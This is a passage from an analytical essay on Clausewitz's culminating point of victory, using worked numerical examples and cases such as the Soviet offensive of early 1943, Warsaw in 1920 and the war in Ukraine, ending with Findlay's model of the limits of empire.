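The expanding state can influence how others respond. Fiammenghi gives the example of Britain after 1815, which took no territory in continental Europe and could side with whichever powers opposed the current threat. After the Second World War the United States paid for European recovery, and its growing power provoked little resistance there. An attacker can also disguise its aims, as Hitler did before 1939, but this works only until other states compare its promises with its conquests.

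Halting an advance takes less strength than reversing it. The defender's allies need only make it not worthwhile for the attacker to go further, and the attacker may keep the territory it has already taken. To drive the attacker back, they must be strong enough to attack, and they have the best chance when its troops are dispersed and far from their supply bases, as the UN forces in Korea were in November 1950.

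## Why attackers go too far and why the reverse is severe

The UN troops in Korea were still advancing when the Chinese threw them back. Their defeat illustrates a puzzle that Clausewitz left at the end of chapter 5. If defence is the stronger form of war, an army that can still advance should easily be able to hold its ground. He accepted that history contradicted this, since the danger of a reverse is often greatest just as an attack turns into a defence.

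### What remains of the defence

Clausewitz argued that defence is strong only because of certain supports, and that an invader loses most of them. He named four: the use of the ground, a theatre of war prepared in advance, the help of the people, and the advantage of waiting.

An army that halts deep in enemy country can still use the terrain for defence, but it usually has no prepared theatre, because the fortresses and depots there belonged to the enemy, and the people now help the other side. Clausewitz thought it also loses much of the advantage of waiting. A defender gains from waiting when his opponent hesitates to attack, and whole campaigns had passed that way, but a government that has just lost a province is much less likely to hesitate. The Austrian marshal Daun left Frederick the Great in peace in Silesia and Saxony, and Clausewitz was sure he would never have done so in Bohemia.

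Clausewitz probably overestimated how much terrain helps an invader that stops to defend. The invader can use the hills and rivers where it stops, but it has had no time to study or fortify them, and the best position may be 50 km behind it.

In the earlier example, the attacker had 200 − 25*d* thousand men and the defender 100 + 10*d* thousand, with *d* in hundreds of kilometres. Suppose the attacker needs 0.8 times the enemy's strength to hold a position at the frontier, and this ratio rises by 0.12 for every 100 km it advances, as it loses its supports.

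| Distance | Attacker's strength relative to defender's | Relative strength needed to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1.59 | 0.92 |
| 200 km | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 250 km | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 286 km | 1.00 | 1.14 |

At 250 km the attacker has 137,500 men against 125,000, just enough for an improvised defence, which needs 1.1 times the enemy's strength. Beyond that point the attacker can no longer hold its ground, although it outnumbers the enemy until about 286 km and the enemy is still retreating. Its general may well be able to keep advancing over that stretch, because pushing back a beaten enemy who has not yet regrouped takes less strength than withstanding him once he has.

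This shows why stopping late is dangerous, but whether a general stops at 200 km, while he still has strength to spare, depends on what he knows and wants.

### Why the reverse is worse than the advance

Clausewitz thought everyone knew that the reaction to an overextended attack is out of all proportion to the attack itself, so he explained it only briefly. He gave as the two main causes the lack of organisation in the conquered country and the effect of a serious defeat on soldiers who were expecting another victory. The defender becomes bold, sometimes reckless, while the invader loses heart and is glad to escape having lost all his conquests but none of his own territory.

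Retreat also turns temporary losses into permanent ones. After a successful battle, an advancing army controls the battlefield and can collect its wounded, wait for its stragglers and repair its vehicles, whereas a retreating army leaves all of these to the enemy.

A defender who loses a battle falls back on depots, fortresses and recruits, while a defeated invader has only a road with small garrisons along it. Suppose that 10,000 of the 25,000 men the attacker's field army loses over each 100 km are guards posted along its route. At 300 km the field army has 125,000 men, with another 30,000 guarding the road behind it. If the army withdraws in good order, it picks up the guards as it goes. In a rout, the pursuers may reach the guards first, and each group of guards is too small to resist, so a single defeat endangers all 155,000 men.

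The victorious defender also loses strength as he advances. The Russians lost most of their main army chasing Napoleon, and the Chinese exhausted themselves south of Seoul. A reverse therefore tends to have its own limit, although the defender may reach it too late to save the original attacker.

### The Soviet offensive of early 1943

In November 1942 the Red Army surrounded the German Sixth Army at Stalingrad. Over the next two months it also broke the Romanian, Italian and Hungarian armies that guarded the German flanks along the river Don. By late January the German line was open for 200 miles, according to *The Countermarch*, a chapter of the US Army's history of the eastern front.

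The Stavka, the Soviet supreme headquarters, ordered two new offensives to exploit this. In Operation Gallop, the Southwestern Front (a "front" was a group of armies) would cross the river Donets, drive to the Dnieper and the Sea of Azov, and cut off the German armies further east. In Operation Star, the Voronezh Front would take Kharkov and, if it could, go on to the Dnieper. *Prelude to Kursk*, a study based partly on Soviet archives, describes how the Stavka drew up these plans while earlier operations were still under way and enlarged them after each success. The Stavka added Kursk to the objectives on 26 January. On 6 February it ordered a further offensive towards Bryansk and Smolensk to finish off the German army group in the centre by mid-March.

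The Southwestern Front had about 325,000 men and 362 tanks against 160,000 men and 100 tanks on the German side. The Voronezh Front outnumbered the Germans three to one in men and tanks on the way to Kharkov. But many Soviet divisions had been fighting without a break since mid-December and were at only 40–60% of full strength. Much of the heavy artillery was still at Stalingrad, and the troops were already 150 to 220 miles from the railways that supplied them. Neither front had much in reserve.

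#### The advance

At first this hardly seemed to matter. Soviet troops took Kursk on 8 February, Belgorod a day later and Kharkov on the 16th. A mobile group under General Markian Popov, with 55,000 men and 212 tanks, cut the main railway behind the German southern armies. By 18 February there was a 110-mile gap in the German line. No German troops stood between the Soviet tanks and Field Marshal Erich von Manstein's headquarters, 36 miles away at Zaporozhye on the Dnieper. Hitler was there at the time. Vego puts the whole offensive at 750 miles wide and, in the south, 435 miles deep.

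The Soviet command believed the Germans were fleeing to the Dnieper, and it had considerable evidence for this. On 6 February Manstein had persuaded Hitler to give up the eastern part of the Donets basin. Two German armies then withdrew 100 miles in nine days, blowing up mines and factories as they left, while several hundred thousand civilians moved west behind them. The SS Panzer Corps abandoned Kharkov although Hitler had ordered it to stay.

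Manstein was in fact moving the Fourth Panzer Army from his right wing to his left to strike the Soviet columns from the side. Soviet airmen saw large concentrations of tanks on 19 and 20 February. The chief of staff of the Southwestern Front took them for part of a German withdrawal, and the front's commander, General Nikolai Vatutin, told his mobile groups to carry out their missions "at any cost".

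#### The counterattack

The Germans attacked on 20 February. One SS division drove south behind the leading Soviet troops and took Pavlograd the next day, while other armoured divisions closed in from the south and east. The German air force, which had averaged 350 sorties a day in January, now flew about 1,000. The Soviet tanks nearest to Zaporozhye had run out of fuel 12 miles short of the city. According to HistoryNet, one Soviet formation after another was running out of fuel when the Germans attacked.

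According to some accounts, Popov doubted that the Germans were fleeing. But *The Countermarch* cites an intercepted radio message of 22 February in which his staff reported that it meant to block the German "retreat". The message is better evidence than later recollection, although the staff may have been repeating what its superiors wanted to hear. A day later, Popov's group had lost most of its communications and was putting down panic in one of its units.

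By 5 March the Germans were back along much of the Donets. They retook Kharkov by the 14th and Belgorod on the 18th, and then the thaw and their own exhaustion stopped them.

Soviet losses are uncertain. Manstein's memoirs give 23,000 dead, 9,000 prisoners and 615 tanks for the fighting between the Donets and the Dnieper. The Southwestern Front had far fewer tanks than that at the end of January, so the tank figure must include reinforcements, be exaggerated, or both. *Prelude to Kursk* reports that the Germans destroyed the whole Third Tank Army south of Kharkov, whereas *The Countermarch* puts the loss there at three rifle divisions and three tank brigades.

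The reversal was severe but partial. The Red Army lost Kharkov, Belgorod and, in places, well over 100 miles of ground. It kept Kursk, Rostov and most of what it had won since November, and its southern front was still more than 250 miles west of Stalingrad. Its commanders had had some warning. According to *Prelude to Kursk*, the Southwestern Front's offensive had faltered by mid-February after failing to overcome the German defences at Slavyansk and Voroshilovgrad, but its mobile groups raced on into the German rear.

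S. M. Shtemenko, who served on the Soviet General Staff, later wrote that both fronts should have halted in January to bring up supplies and replacements. That is easier to see in hindsight. If the Germans really had been fleeing, a halt would have let them escape.

### What carries a commander past the limit

Clausewitz explained why attackers go too far by momentum. A force that could stop a moving body given time may fail if it has to act at once, and he thought reasons worked the same way. Once a commander has set his mind on a goal, the arguments for stopping take time to persuade him, and meanwhile the army keeps moving. Clausewitz compared the attacker to a horse pulling a load uphill, which finds it easier to go on than to stop.

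Stopping can give the enemy time, so pressing on is not always a mistake. When three Soviet armies became entangled in the streets of Kharkov, sorting them out took three days, which the SS troops south of the city used to prepare their defences. HistoryNet blames Soviet doctrine for the overreach, arguing that commanders trained in "deep battle", which meant feeding wave after wave of troops into the enemy's rear, recognised no limits. Soviet theorists had called for an uninterrupted offensive. But Stalin had killed the leading theorists in 1937–38 and their ideas had fallen into disgrace. Their theory also required strong reserves, which neither front had. Doctrine may have encouraged the Stavka to press on, but it does not explain why the Stavka tried to do so without those reserves.

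Commanders can also guess wrongly whether a defeat will stun the enemy or rouse him. The blog post *Carl von Clausewitz, On War, Book VII, Chapters 5 and 22* quotes a modern translation in which Clausewitz says that judging which side is stronger is often "entirely a matter of the imagination". He compared an army that collapses to a Bologna phial, a glass vessel that withstands a knock but shatters if its surface is scratched. By early 1943 the Stavka, the Soviet headquarters, had seen the Hungarian and Italian armies collapse and counted 102 enemy divisions smashed. It then treated the Germans as if they were equally close to collapse. But two German infantry divisions that the Red Army surrounded in the first week of Gallop fought their way out within days, and Manstein's worn-out infantry kept holding long stretches of the line with hardly any tanks.

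#### Late and flattering reports

Even an accurate report can arrive too late. Suppose the attacker in the worked example covers 15 km a day, reports on its strength are three days old when the general reads them, and his order to halt takes two days to reach everyone. If he orders a halt as soon as the reports show the army at its limit of 250 km, it will have advanced for five days past that limit and will stop at 325 km. There it has about 119,000 men against the defender's 132,500. A faster advance makes the error larger, so the most successful attackers most need early warning.

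Reports also tend to become more optimistic as they move up the chain of command. *The Countermarch* describes how the SS Panzer Corps used its own channels to Hitler's headquarters to send optimistic accounts of what it could do and to blame the army for its setbacks. Manstein suspected that these messages had given Hitler the idea that Kharkov could be held, and he stopped them when he took over the sector. On the Soviet side, Vego describes higher headquarters constantly pressing their subordinates to keep up the pace. Officers who had lived through Stalin's purge had good reason to be afraid of saying they couldn't.

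This seems to have mattered more in 1943 than a lack of information. The airmen had seen the German tanks, but the staff interpreted the sightings as evidence of the retreat it already believed in.

#### Losses that seem to demand a result

Men and tanks that an army has already lost are gone whether it halts or not, so only future gains and losses should count. People often find this hard to accept. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), some business students chose which division of a company to fund and then learned how it had done. Those whose choice had gone badly then gave that division more money than students who had inherited the same bad result from someone else.

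Something similar may have happened in the offensive toward Bryansk. The Second Tank Army set out for its starting line with 408 tanks and had only 182 ready to attack after a march of some 130 miles through snow and mud. The offensive began on 25 February, ten days late and five days after Manstein began his counterattack. Further north, the Sixteenth Army had gained 7 km with huge losses. On 7 March, with the Voronezh Front in serious trouble, the Stavka diverted two of the armies meant for the offensive but would not call it off. It chose a nearer objective, Orel, and ordered the Sixteenth Army to attack again, this time with reinforcements.

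*Prelude to Kursk* presents this as stubbornness, and the repeated attacks do look like an attempt to make up for earlier losses. But the Stavka also had forward-looking reasons to continue. It hoped that success in the north would make Manstein's counterattack irrelevant, and cavalry on the offensive's left wing had just advanced 100 miles into the German rear. The orders alone don't show how much each motive mattered. Staw's experiment can separate the two because it compares people who faced the same prospects and differed only in whether they had made the first decision themselves.

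### Interests that gain from expansion

A state may also go too far because some of its people benefit from expansion even when the country as a whole does not. Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) bases a theory of overexpansion on this. The gains from a conquest or an arms programme often go to a small group, such as a navy, a colonial trading firm or the arms industry, while taxpayers and conscripts share the burden. A small group with much to gain organises more easily than a large public in which each person loses a little.

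Groups like these can trade support, which political scientists call logrolling. Suppose three groups each want a different campaign. Each campaign is worth 10 to the group that wants it and costs the country 15, of which each group pays 1.5. No group benefits from another's campaign, but if they agree to support all three, each group gains 10 and pays 4.5, while the country gains 30 and pays 45. The deal produces three times as much expansion as any one group wanted.

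Snyder's clearest case is Germany before 1914. The navy and heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. The great landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which hurt Russia. The army wanted a plan for a rapid offensive, which threatened France. Together these policies helped unite three great powers against Germany, though no single group had intended this.

Such coalitions have to justify themselves to everyone else, and they do so with what Snyder called "myths". These include the claims that conquest makes a state safer, that threats will make opponents back down, and that the loss of one distant position will lead to the loss of the rest. Leaders who repeat these claims for long enough may come to believe them. Snyder expected the worst overexpansion where a few narrow interests shared power, as in Germany and Japan, and less of it in democracies, where the people who bear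 the burden can vote. He thought a strong central leadership could also hold the separate interests in check.

Snyder's comparison covers only five great powers: Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. It is easier to call an expansion excessive once it has failed. Hitler's wars fit the theory badly, since he could override the interest groups around him and went further than most of them wanted. Logrolling also explains little about February 1943, when hardly anyone in the Soviet Union needed persuading to drive the Germans out. The theory is more useful for explaining how a state passes the culminating point of victory over years or decades than how an army overshoots in a few weeks.

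### Why most generals stop short

All these pressures encourage attackers to go too far, yet Clausewitz thought that most generals stop too early. The number of things they have to guess confuses them, and the sense of danger and responsibility makes them more cautious. Bold and enterprising generals are more likely to pass the culminating point. General Aleksei Kuropatkin, who commanded the Russians in Manchuria in 1904–05, is an example of the cautious majority. He prepared his attacks slowly, began them with too few troops and called them off when he met resistance.

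Military history makes overshooting look more common than it is. The same blog post counts three cases in the Korean War alone, by the North Koreans, the UN forces and the Chinese. But a general who halts 50 km too soon leaves no comparable disaster for historians to study, and nobody can be sure afterwards that he could have gone further. Neither Clausewitz nor anyone else discussed here has counted both kinds of error.

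Stopping short may also be sensible. Suppose that a general's best estimate of his limit is 250 km, that his errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 km, and that each kilometre too far does four times as much harm as each kilometre too few. To minimise the expected harm, he should plan to stop at about 208 km, where the chance of overshooting is one in five. He would then fall short of his true limit four times out of five. Clausewitz would have seen many of those halts as timid, even though the general had decided correctly each time.

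Stopping short can also be a serious mistake if one more push would end the war, but Manstein faced no such prospect in March 1943. On the 21st he proposed crossing the Donets to shorten his line. General Hermann Hoth, commander of the Fourth Panzer Army, refused because his men were worn out and the river was a better defence than open steppe. HistoryNet argues that the Germans had already gone too far by then, because they could never hold the winding river line through the coming year. That may be true, but it is hard to name a line they could have held after their losses at Stalingrad.

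## Postponing and predicting culmination

Clausewitz left finding the culminating point to the commander's judgement. In the 1920s, Soviet officers tried to plan for it, because the Red Army had just lost a campaign by going past it.

### Warsaw, 1920

The Russian Civil War had taught the Red Army not to worry about exhaustion. In 1919 it chased the White army of Admiral Kolchak for more than 2,500 km in three and a half months and grew stronger on the way. It captured food, uniforms and ammunition, and replaced its losses with Urals workers and Siberian peasants. Nikolai Varfolomeyev, who taught at the Red Army's academy, wrote in a 1928 article on these campaigns that commanders had learned to move boldly forward because everything they needed would be at hand (translated in Orenstein, 1990, *Selected Readings in the History of Soviet Operational Art*).

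In July 1920 Mikhail Tukhachevsky's Western Front attacked the Polish army from the river Berezina in Belorussia and pushed it back to the Vistula, near Warsaw, in about six weeks. Tukhachevsky expected the advance to set off a revolution in Poland, but Poles did not volunteer for the Red Army as Belorussians had. Repair gangs restored 12 to 20 km of railway a day, and the troops were never more than 180 km ahead of the track. But the army was short of locomotives and had not organised its depots, so supplies and replacements sat in trains far to the rear. The troops rationed their ammunition and relied on local carts. By the time they reached the Vistula, most divisions had only 2,000 to 3,000 infantrymen.

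Some had wanted to halt at the river Bug and bring up supplies and men, but the high command refused. On 16 August the Polish leader, Józef Piłsudski, attacked Tukhachevsky's weak southern flank with five and a half divisions. He got behind the Soviet armies and drove them out of central Poland. The Soviets lost partly because of supply, but also because a neighbouring front that should have helped cover that flank was attacking Lwów (now Lviv), far to the south-east.

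### The theory of successive operations

Tukhachevsky concluded in 1923 that no attacker could destroy a modern army with one blow. Destroying one would take a series of operations joined by continuous pursuit. Armies kept reserves far behind the front, some in trucks up to 100 km back, so an attacker who broke through would soon meet fresh troops. Soviet forces were also too slow to cut off a retreating enemy.

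Vladimir Triandafillov, a staff officer, argued that the hardest fighting would come at the end of such a series, when the enemy could retreat no further. The attacker's effort therefore had to grow as the offensive went on, although an advancing army usually gets weaker. The Soviet historian R. Savushkin, whose article is also in Orenstein's collection, compiled these figures from Triandafillov's 1929 book:

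| Stage | Depth | Pace | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial operation | 30–50 km | 5–6 km a day | 5–6 days |
| Pursuit | 150–200 km | 8–10 km a day | 18–20 days |
| Decisive operation | 30–50 km | 6–7 km a day | 5–6 days |

Altogether, a group of about five armies would advance some 250 km in a month. Savushkin gives the average pace as 6–7 km a day, but 250 km in 30 days is more than 8 km a day. The repair gangs of 1920 could have kept up even at the faster pace. Casualties, enemy reserves and the number of trains the repaired line could carry would then limit the advance.

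Triandafillov, one of the theory's inventors, tested it in a war game in 1928. The staff planned the initial operation and marked the line where the decisive one would take place. They left the pursuit between the two unplanned because they thought it impossible to guess how the situation would change.

Aleksandr Svechin, a former tsarist general who taught strategy at the academy, also divided war into a series of operations, but he expected sizeable pauses between them. He doubted that the Soviet Union could win by a strategy of annihilation, which aims to destroy the enemy's forces quickly. Such a strategy would take extraordinary victories, and he noted that the Red Army had not won any on its way to the Vistula. Under the conditions of the 1920s he preferred attrition, which wears the enemy down over a long war. Tukhachevsky and his allies called him a defeatist, and in 1926 a congress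 of Soviet military writers sided with Tukhachevsky.

Svechin had the better argument for a peasant country with few trucks, and Tukhachevsky's answer was to mechanise the army. By the 1930s Soviet theorists expected tanks, trucks and aircraft to merge the separate operations into a single deep one. By the early 1940s they expected a front to advance 200–300 km in 15–20 days. Mechanisation had cut the time by a third or more but had hardly changed the depth, probably in part because armies still depended on trains. *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War* puts the limit for operations supplied by motor vehicles at 300–400 km in 1941–45.

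Soviet officers later explained the defeat near Kharkov in 1943 in similar terms. A translated Soviet article, CIA (1973), attributes it mainly to the troops losing contact with their supply bases and running out of fuel and ammunition. Another translation, CIA (1973), adds that Soviet operations that year were shallow because the railways were wrecked and trucks were scarce, and that new truck units later changed this. But supply does not explain why the Soviet command misread Manstein's preparations.

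### Ways to go further

The effect of railway repair is easy to calculate. Suppose an army advances *v* km a day, its engineers restore *r* km of track a day, and its trucks can supply it up to *R* km beyond the last working station. If *v* is greater than *r*, the army outruns its supplies after:

distance = *vR*/(*v* − *r*)

If trucks can reach 300 km from the railhead, the army advances 20 km a day and engineers repair 10 km of railway a day, the army can go 600 km. If the engineers repair 15 km a day, it can go 1,200 km. If they keep pace with the army, this particular limit disappears. But the formula doesn't include the supply of trains, and in 1920 the Red Army ran short of everything within 180 km of a working railway.

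Forward depots help in a similar way by letting an army build up stocks near the front before it needs them. Vego also recommends limited intermediate objectives, with a pause planned after one of them. This lets the commander choose in advance where to stop, such as behind a river or at a railway junction, rather than stopping wherever his army becomes exhausted. However, more objectives slow the advance.

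A second echelon is a force that the commander holds back to relieve tired troops. It keeps some units fresh until late in the offensive without making the army any larger. In early 1943 the Soviet fronts in the south had no such reserve. When they needed troops for a new task, they had to pull divisions out of the line, which left new weak points.

Pausing the attack is sometimes the simplest way to postpone culmination. Flanigan (1991), in *The Culminating Point and U.S. Army Tactical Doctrine*, gives the example of General Patton in 1944. Eisenhower had given Montgomery priority for fuel, but Patton kept attacking, and some of his leading units ran out of fuel in front of the enemy. Flanigan thinks a pause might have eased the shortage.

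### What a pause costs

An operational pause is a planned halt in which the attacker rebuilds strength. It also gives the defender time to recover, so it does not always help.

Suppose the attacker gains *a* men during the pause and the defender gains *b*, and that afterwards each side's strength changes by the same amount per kilometre as before. If the attacker needs *h* times the defender's strength to hold its ground at the old limit, the pause moves the limit outward only if:

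*a* > *hb*

In the earlier example, the attacker reached its limit at 250 km, where it needed 1.1 times the defender's strength. It therefore has to gain more than 1.1 men for every man the defender gains. Suppose it pauses for four weeks at 200 km and gains 10,000 men a week, while the defender gains *g* thousand a week. The strength needed to hold still rises with distance, so the new limit, *d* in hundreds of kilometres, is where:

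200 + 40 − 25*d* = (0.8 + 0.12*d*) × (100 + 4*g* + 10*d*)

| Defender's gain per week | New limit |
|---|---|
| None | 327 km |
| 5,000 | 283 km |
| 9,000 | 251 km |
| 10,000 | 243 km |
| 12,000 | 227 km |

If both sides gain 10,000 men a week, the attacker ends the pause with 40,000 more men but has to stop 7 km sooner.

The best length for a pause depends on how quickly each side recovers. An attacker often recovers quickly at first, as stragglers, delayed trains and repaired vehicles reach the front, and then more slowly. A defender who is raising new armies may recover slowly at first and faster later. The attacker should move again once its weekly gain falls to *h* times the defender's. A pause can also lower *h* if the attacker uses the time to dig in and build depots.

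The Germans benefited from a pause in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71. By September 1870 their advance had stalled, with almost half the army besieging Paris and Metz while the French raised new armies in the south. Vego thinks the Germans were very vulnerable at this point. But Metz surrendered in late October, which freed the troops around it, and the Germans resumed their offensive. At El Alamein in July 1942, Rommel paused for several days to rest and then attacked again, but the British repulsed him, and he lost men and equipment that he badly needed that autumn.

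A halt on the Bug would probably have made Tukhachevsky's defeat less severe, but it is less clear that he would have taken Warsaw. The Red Army had a lot to gain from a halt, because its missing men and supplies already existed and only had to come forward. But the Poles were close to their own depots and were getting supplies from France and Britain.

### From Clausewitz to the American manuals

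The US Army brought the culminating point into its doctrine in the 1986 edition of FM 100-5, its main operations manual, as one of three key concepts for planning a campaign. In the definition Flanigan quotes, an attacker reaches the point when its strength "no longer significantly exceeds that of the defender". This usually happens before the point Clausewitz had in mind, because an army can often hold its ground against a somewhat stronger enemy.

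Flanigan then checked nine other army publications, some of them drafts, for guidance to commanders on culmination. None defined the term, and the glossary in one defined the other two key concepts but left this one out. The manuals did discuss fatigue, resupply and rebuilding worn-out units, so officers were learning how to postpone culmination without learning the term.

The 1993 edition extended the concept to defenders. According to *Climax or Conclusion* (Flynn, 1993), a defender now culminated when it could no longer defend successfully or go over to a counteroffensive. Clausewitz had already described a different culminating point for the defender, which comes when the defender has nothing more to gain by waiting and has to act. A defender can reach that point while still strong.

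Flynn objected that good leadership can carry troops past the culminating point as the manual defines it. One of his examples is Little Round Top at Gettysburg in 1863, where a Union regiment nearly out of ammunition charged with bayonets and drove the attackers off. The objection is fair when the definition is applied to small units, which can fight on courage for a few minutes, but it doesn't extend to an army that has to go a month without ammunition.

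Culmination is still part of American doctrine, and *Depth Theory* lists it among the elements of operational art, the planning of campaigns. Joint doctrine now defines the culminating point as the point where a force can no longer continue its form of operations, whether attack or defence. Because this definition no longer mentions the enemy, it also covers what Flanigan calls unilateral culmination, in which a force wears itself out. His example is the American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980, which failed without any Iranian action, largely because of mechanical breakdowns.

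The current definition also leaves out Clausewitz's main warning, which was about attackers who could still advance but could no longer safely stop. Under this definition, an army that can still attack has not culminated, however exposed it is.

### Does strategic culmination happen only once?

According to Vego, a campaign can have several culminating points at the operational level, but a war can have only one at the strategic level, where the resources of the whole nation count. At the lower, tactical level, culmination happens in a single engagement, and a commander can often fix it by sending in fresh troops or supplies.

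His account of the Franco-Prussian War casts doubt on this. He writes that the Germans reached a culminating point in September 1870 and another in mid-December, when they lacked the troops to exploit their victories. He calls the second one "a rare occurrence in history" but does not give its level. If both were operational, a second one should not be rare, since he says a campaign can have several, and if both were strategic, the war had two strategic culminating points.

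The claim may be true by definition. For Vego, strategic culmination comes when an attacker's resources have fallen so far that it has no chance of success. An attacker that later recovers still had a chance, so it had not culminated. But then nobody can be sure that a state has culminated until the war is over, because a new ally or a large mobilisation can restore a state that looked finished. Von Kirchbach makes a more modest claim, that only one side in a war can use the culminating point of victory successfully, which allows for any number of recoveries.

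### Gray's doubts

In a 1999 article, "Why Strategy Is Difficult", the strategist Colin Gray questioned whether culminating points are a useful idea. Vego replied that the concept is problematic but has helped explain campaigns and will remain essential for understanding future wars. He also conceded that most of the factors behind culmination cannot be measured.

Vego's reply is convincing as an explanation, since it helps to know that Tukhachevsky's army was already very weak when Piłsudski struck. But a commander needs to know this beforehand. *Why Strategy is Different* (Gray, 2019) argues more generally that strategy, unlike tactics, can be verified only through its later consequences. If that also holds for culmination, the concept will be much more useful to historians than to generals.

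### Warning signs

Some signs of culmination appear early enough for commanders to act. Before Warsaw, the Red Army was rationing ammunition, its divisions were shrinking and its replacements were not arriving. The thin Soviet spearheads of early 1943 and Rommel's worn-out army at El Alamein were similar warnings.

Flanigan suggests drawing separate limits for fuel, ammunition, physical endurance and morale. An army with fuel for ten days but ammunition for four will be in trouble after four days. Success can extend some of these limits, since a victory raises morale, and enemy action can reduce them.

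Most of these signs concern only the attacker, but culmination in Clausewitz's sense also depends on the defender. Vego thinks culmination is easiest to judge at the tactical level and harder at higher levels, where more factors affect it. The signs were present at El Alamein, but he finds that neither side recognised them.

### The war in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a good test because many people made public forecasts about it before they knew the result.

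#### The advance on Kyiv

Russian forces invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and tried to take Kyiv quickly, mainly from Belarus to the north. They failed to capture the capital or open a working air bridge at the nearby Hostomel airport, and a long column of their vehicles stalled on the roads. Ukrainian troops held the city of Chernihiv and attacked the supply routes. On 25 March Russia's military announced that it would concentrate on the Donbas, in the east, and by early April its troops had left the Kyiv region.

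Kyiv is only about 100 km from Belarus, so distance cannot explain this failure. CNA's *Russia's Railway Troops* (2023) describes how the Russian military relies on railways to sustain its forces. North of Kyiv, the invaders had to depend mostly on trucks on a few exposed roads. The plan also seems to have assumed that Ukraine would collapse, much as Tukhachevsky had counted on a Polish revolution. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that Tukhachevsky, Svechin and Triandafillov would all have found a lot to criticise in Russia's conduct of the war.

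In mid-March the retired American general Ben Hodges said the Russian attack was about ten days from its culminating point. On 19 March the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that Russia's initial campaign had already culminated. Both were right about Kyiv. But the reversal that followed was milder than Clausewitz would have expected. The Russians withdrew without a rout, moved many of the troops east and kept most of what they had taken in the south.

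#### Later forecasts

In July 2022 Richard Moore, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said that Russia was about to run out of steam. He expected it to have to pause within weeks, which would give Ukraine a chance to strike back. Russia did pause, and in September the Ukrainians broke through a thinly held part of the front and recaptured most of the occupied Kharkiv region within days.

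Russia then called up 300,000 reservists and stabilised the front. Anyone who had concluded in September that Russia had culminated strategically would have been wrong, or at least much too early.

At the end of December 2022 the Institute for the Study of War judged that the Russian offensive against the city of Bakhmut was culminating. The offensive slowed but did not stop, and Russian forces took the nearby town of Soledar in January and Bakhmut itself in May. The Wagner mercenary group had recruited tens of thousands of prisoners and was willing to lose them in assaults that gained little ground. The institute had said that a culminated force might keep making small, ineffective attacks. That qualification is reasonable, but it makes such a forecast hard to refute, and losing a city was more than a small setback for Ukraine.

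Ukraine began its own major offensive in June 2023, aiming to cut through the occupied south. In August the American press reported that US intelligence did not expect it to reach the city of Melitopol. As predicted, Ukrainian troops fell short, advancing less than 20 km on the main axis before the offensive ended that autumn. But Russia did not inflict a setback nearly as large as the one at Kharkiv.

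Many people at the time called the war a stalemate. *Positional Warfare in Alexander Svechin's Strategy* (Garicano, Mappes and Kagan, April 2024) argued instead that at least one side could still make progress. In August Ukraine seized part of Russia's Kursk region. Russia took roughly 4,000 km² in 2024, with very heavy casualties. By spring 2025 it had recovered nearly all of its land in Kursk, and it was still advancing in eastern Ukraine that year.

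These prominent forecasts are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often such predictions come true. The successful forecasts of culmination concerned a particular offensive, looked only a few weeks or months ahead, and relied on shortages that were already visible. The Bakhmut forecast had those advantages too, but it underestimated how many men Russia could find and was prepared to lose. Outsiders can count destroyed trucks in satellite photographs, but they have much less evidence for predicting whether a government will recruit prisoners en masse to keep an attack going.

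## Where states and empires stop growing

A campaign can fail within weeks, but an empire has decades to adjust. It can raise more soldiers, settle the land it has taken and recruit the people who live there. Whether it then reaches a limit to its expansion depends on how it divides its people between fighting and other work.

### Soldiers and workers

In the 1990s the economist Ronald Findlay, in *Towards A Model of Territorial Expansion and the Limits of Empire*, built a model of this choice. A people of size *N* lives in the middle of a flat plain, surrounded by neighbours who have no common strategy. Some of them are workers, *L*, and the rest are soldiers, *A*:

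*L* + *A* = *N*

The soldiers win land and hold it. An army of size *A* controls a circle of territory, *T*(*A*). Each additional soldier extends the circle's radius by less than the one before, for a reason much like the one Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient describes. Output, *Q*(*L*, *T*), requires both labour and land, so unfarmed land produces nothing. The army is a permanent expense because the neighbours would retake any land it left unguarded.

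One more soldier brings in some land but leaves one person fewer to work it. Output is highest where the two effects are equal:

∂*Q*/∂*L* = ∂*Q*/∂*T* × d*T*/d*A*

The left side is what one more worker would add to output. The right side is the land that one more soldier would win, multiplied by what each unit of that land would add to output.

Suppose output is *Q* = *L*^0.5 × *T*^0.5, where *L* is the number of workers and *T* is territory. Suppose also that territory is proportional to *A*^0.5, where *A* is the number of soldiers, and that the population *N* is 90,000. Holding twice as much land then takes four times as many soldiers. An extra worker adds 0.5*Q*/*L* to output and an extra soldier adds 0.25*Q*/*A*. These are equal when *L* = 2*A*, so output is highest with an army of 30,000, a third of the population. The table gives territory and output as percentages of their levels with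 that army.

| Soldiers | Territory | Output | What an extra soldier adds, relative to an extra worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 58 | 88 | 4 times as much |
| 20,000 | 82 | 98 | 1.75 times as much |
| 30,000 | 100 | 100 | The same |
| 45,000 | 122 | 96 | Half as much |
| 60,000 | 141 | 84 | A quarter as much |

Doubling the army from 30,000 to 60,000 adds 41% to the territory but cuts output by about 16%. The empire would look more successful on a map while its people became poorer. Output changes little near the best army size. An army of 20,000 gives up less than 3% of output, so a government could be far from the best size and hardly notice.

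In this model, an empire stops growing without being defeated. An empire with 30,000 soldiers can stay the same size for as long as conditions stay the same, and reaching the limit does not in itself make it likely to lose territory.

But conditions change. Findlay gives the example of the steppe nomads north of China, who became harder to keep out after learning to use iron weapons through contact with the Chinese. If the same army could hold 20% less land, the best army in the numerical example would still be 30,000, but territory would fall by 20% and output by about 11%, even though the empire had never expanded too far.

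The model assumes that somebody chooses the army to suit the whole people. Findlay concedes that most historical empires had great difficulty collecting taxes, so many could not have paid for the best army. He cites some evidence that rulers thought along these lines, from the historian C. R. Whittaker, who found that Roman emperors were at least crudely aware of what further conquest would cost them. Whittaker also rejected the old idea that Rome stopped at the Rhine and the Danube because rivers make natural frontiers.

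### Conquered people

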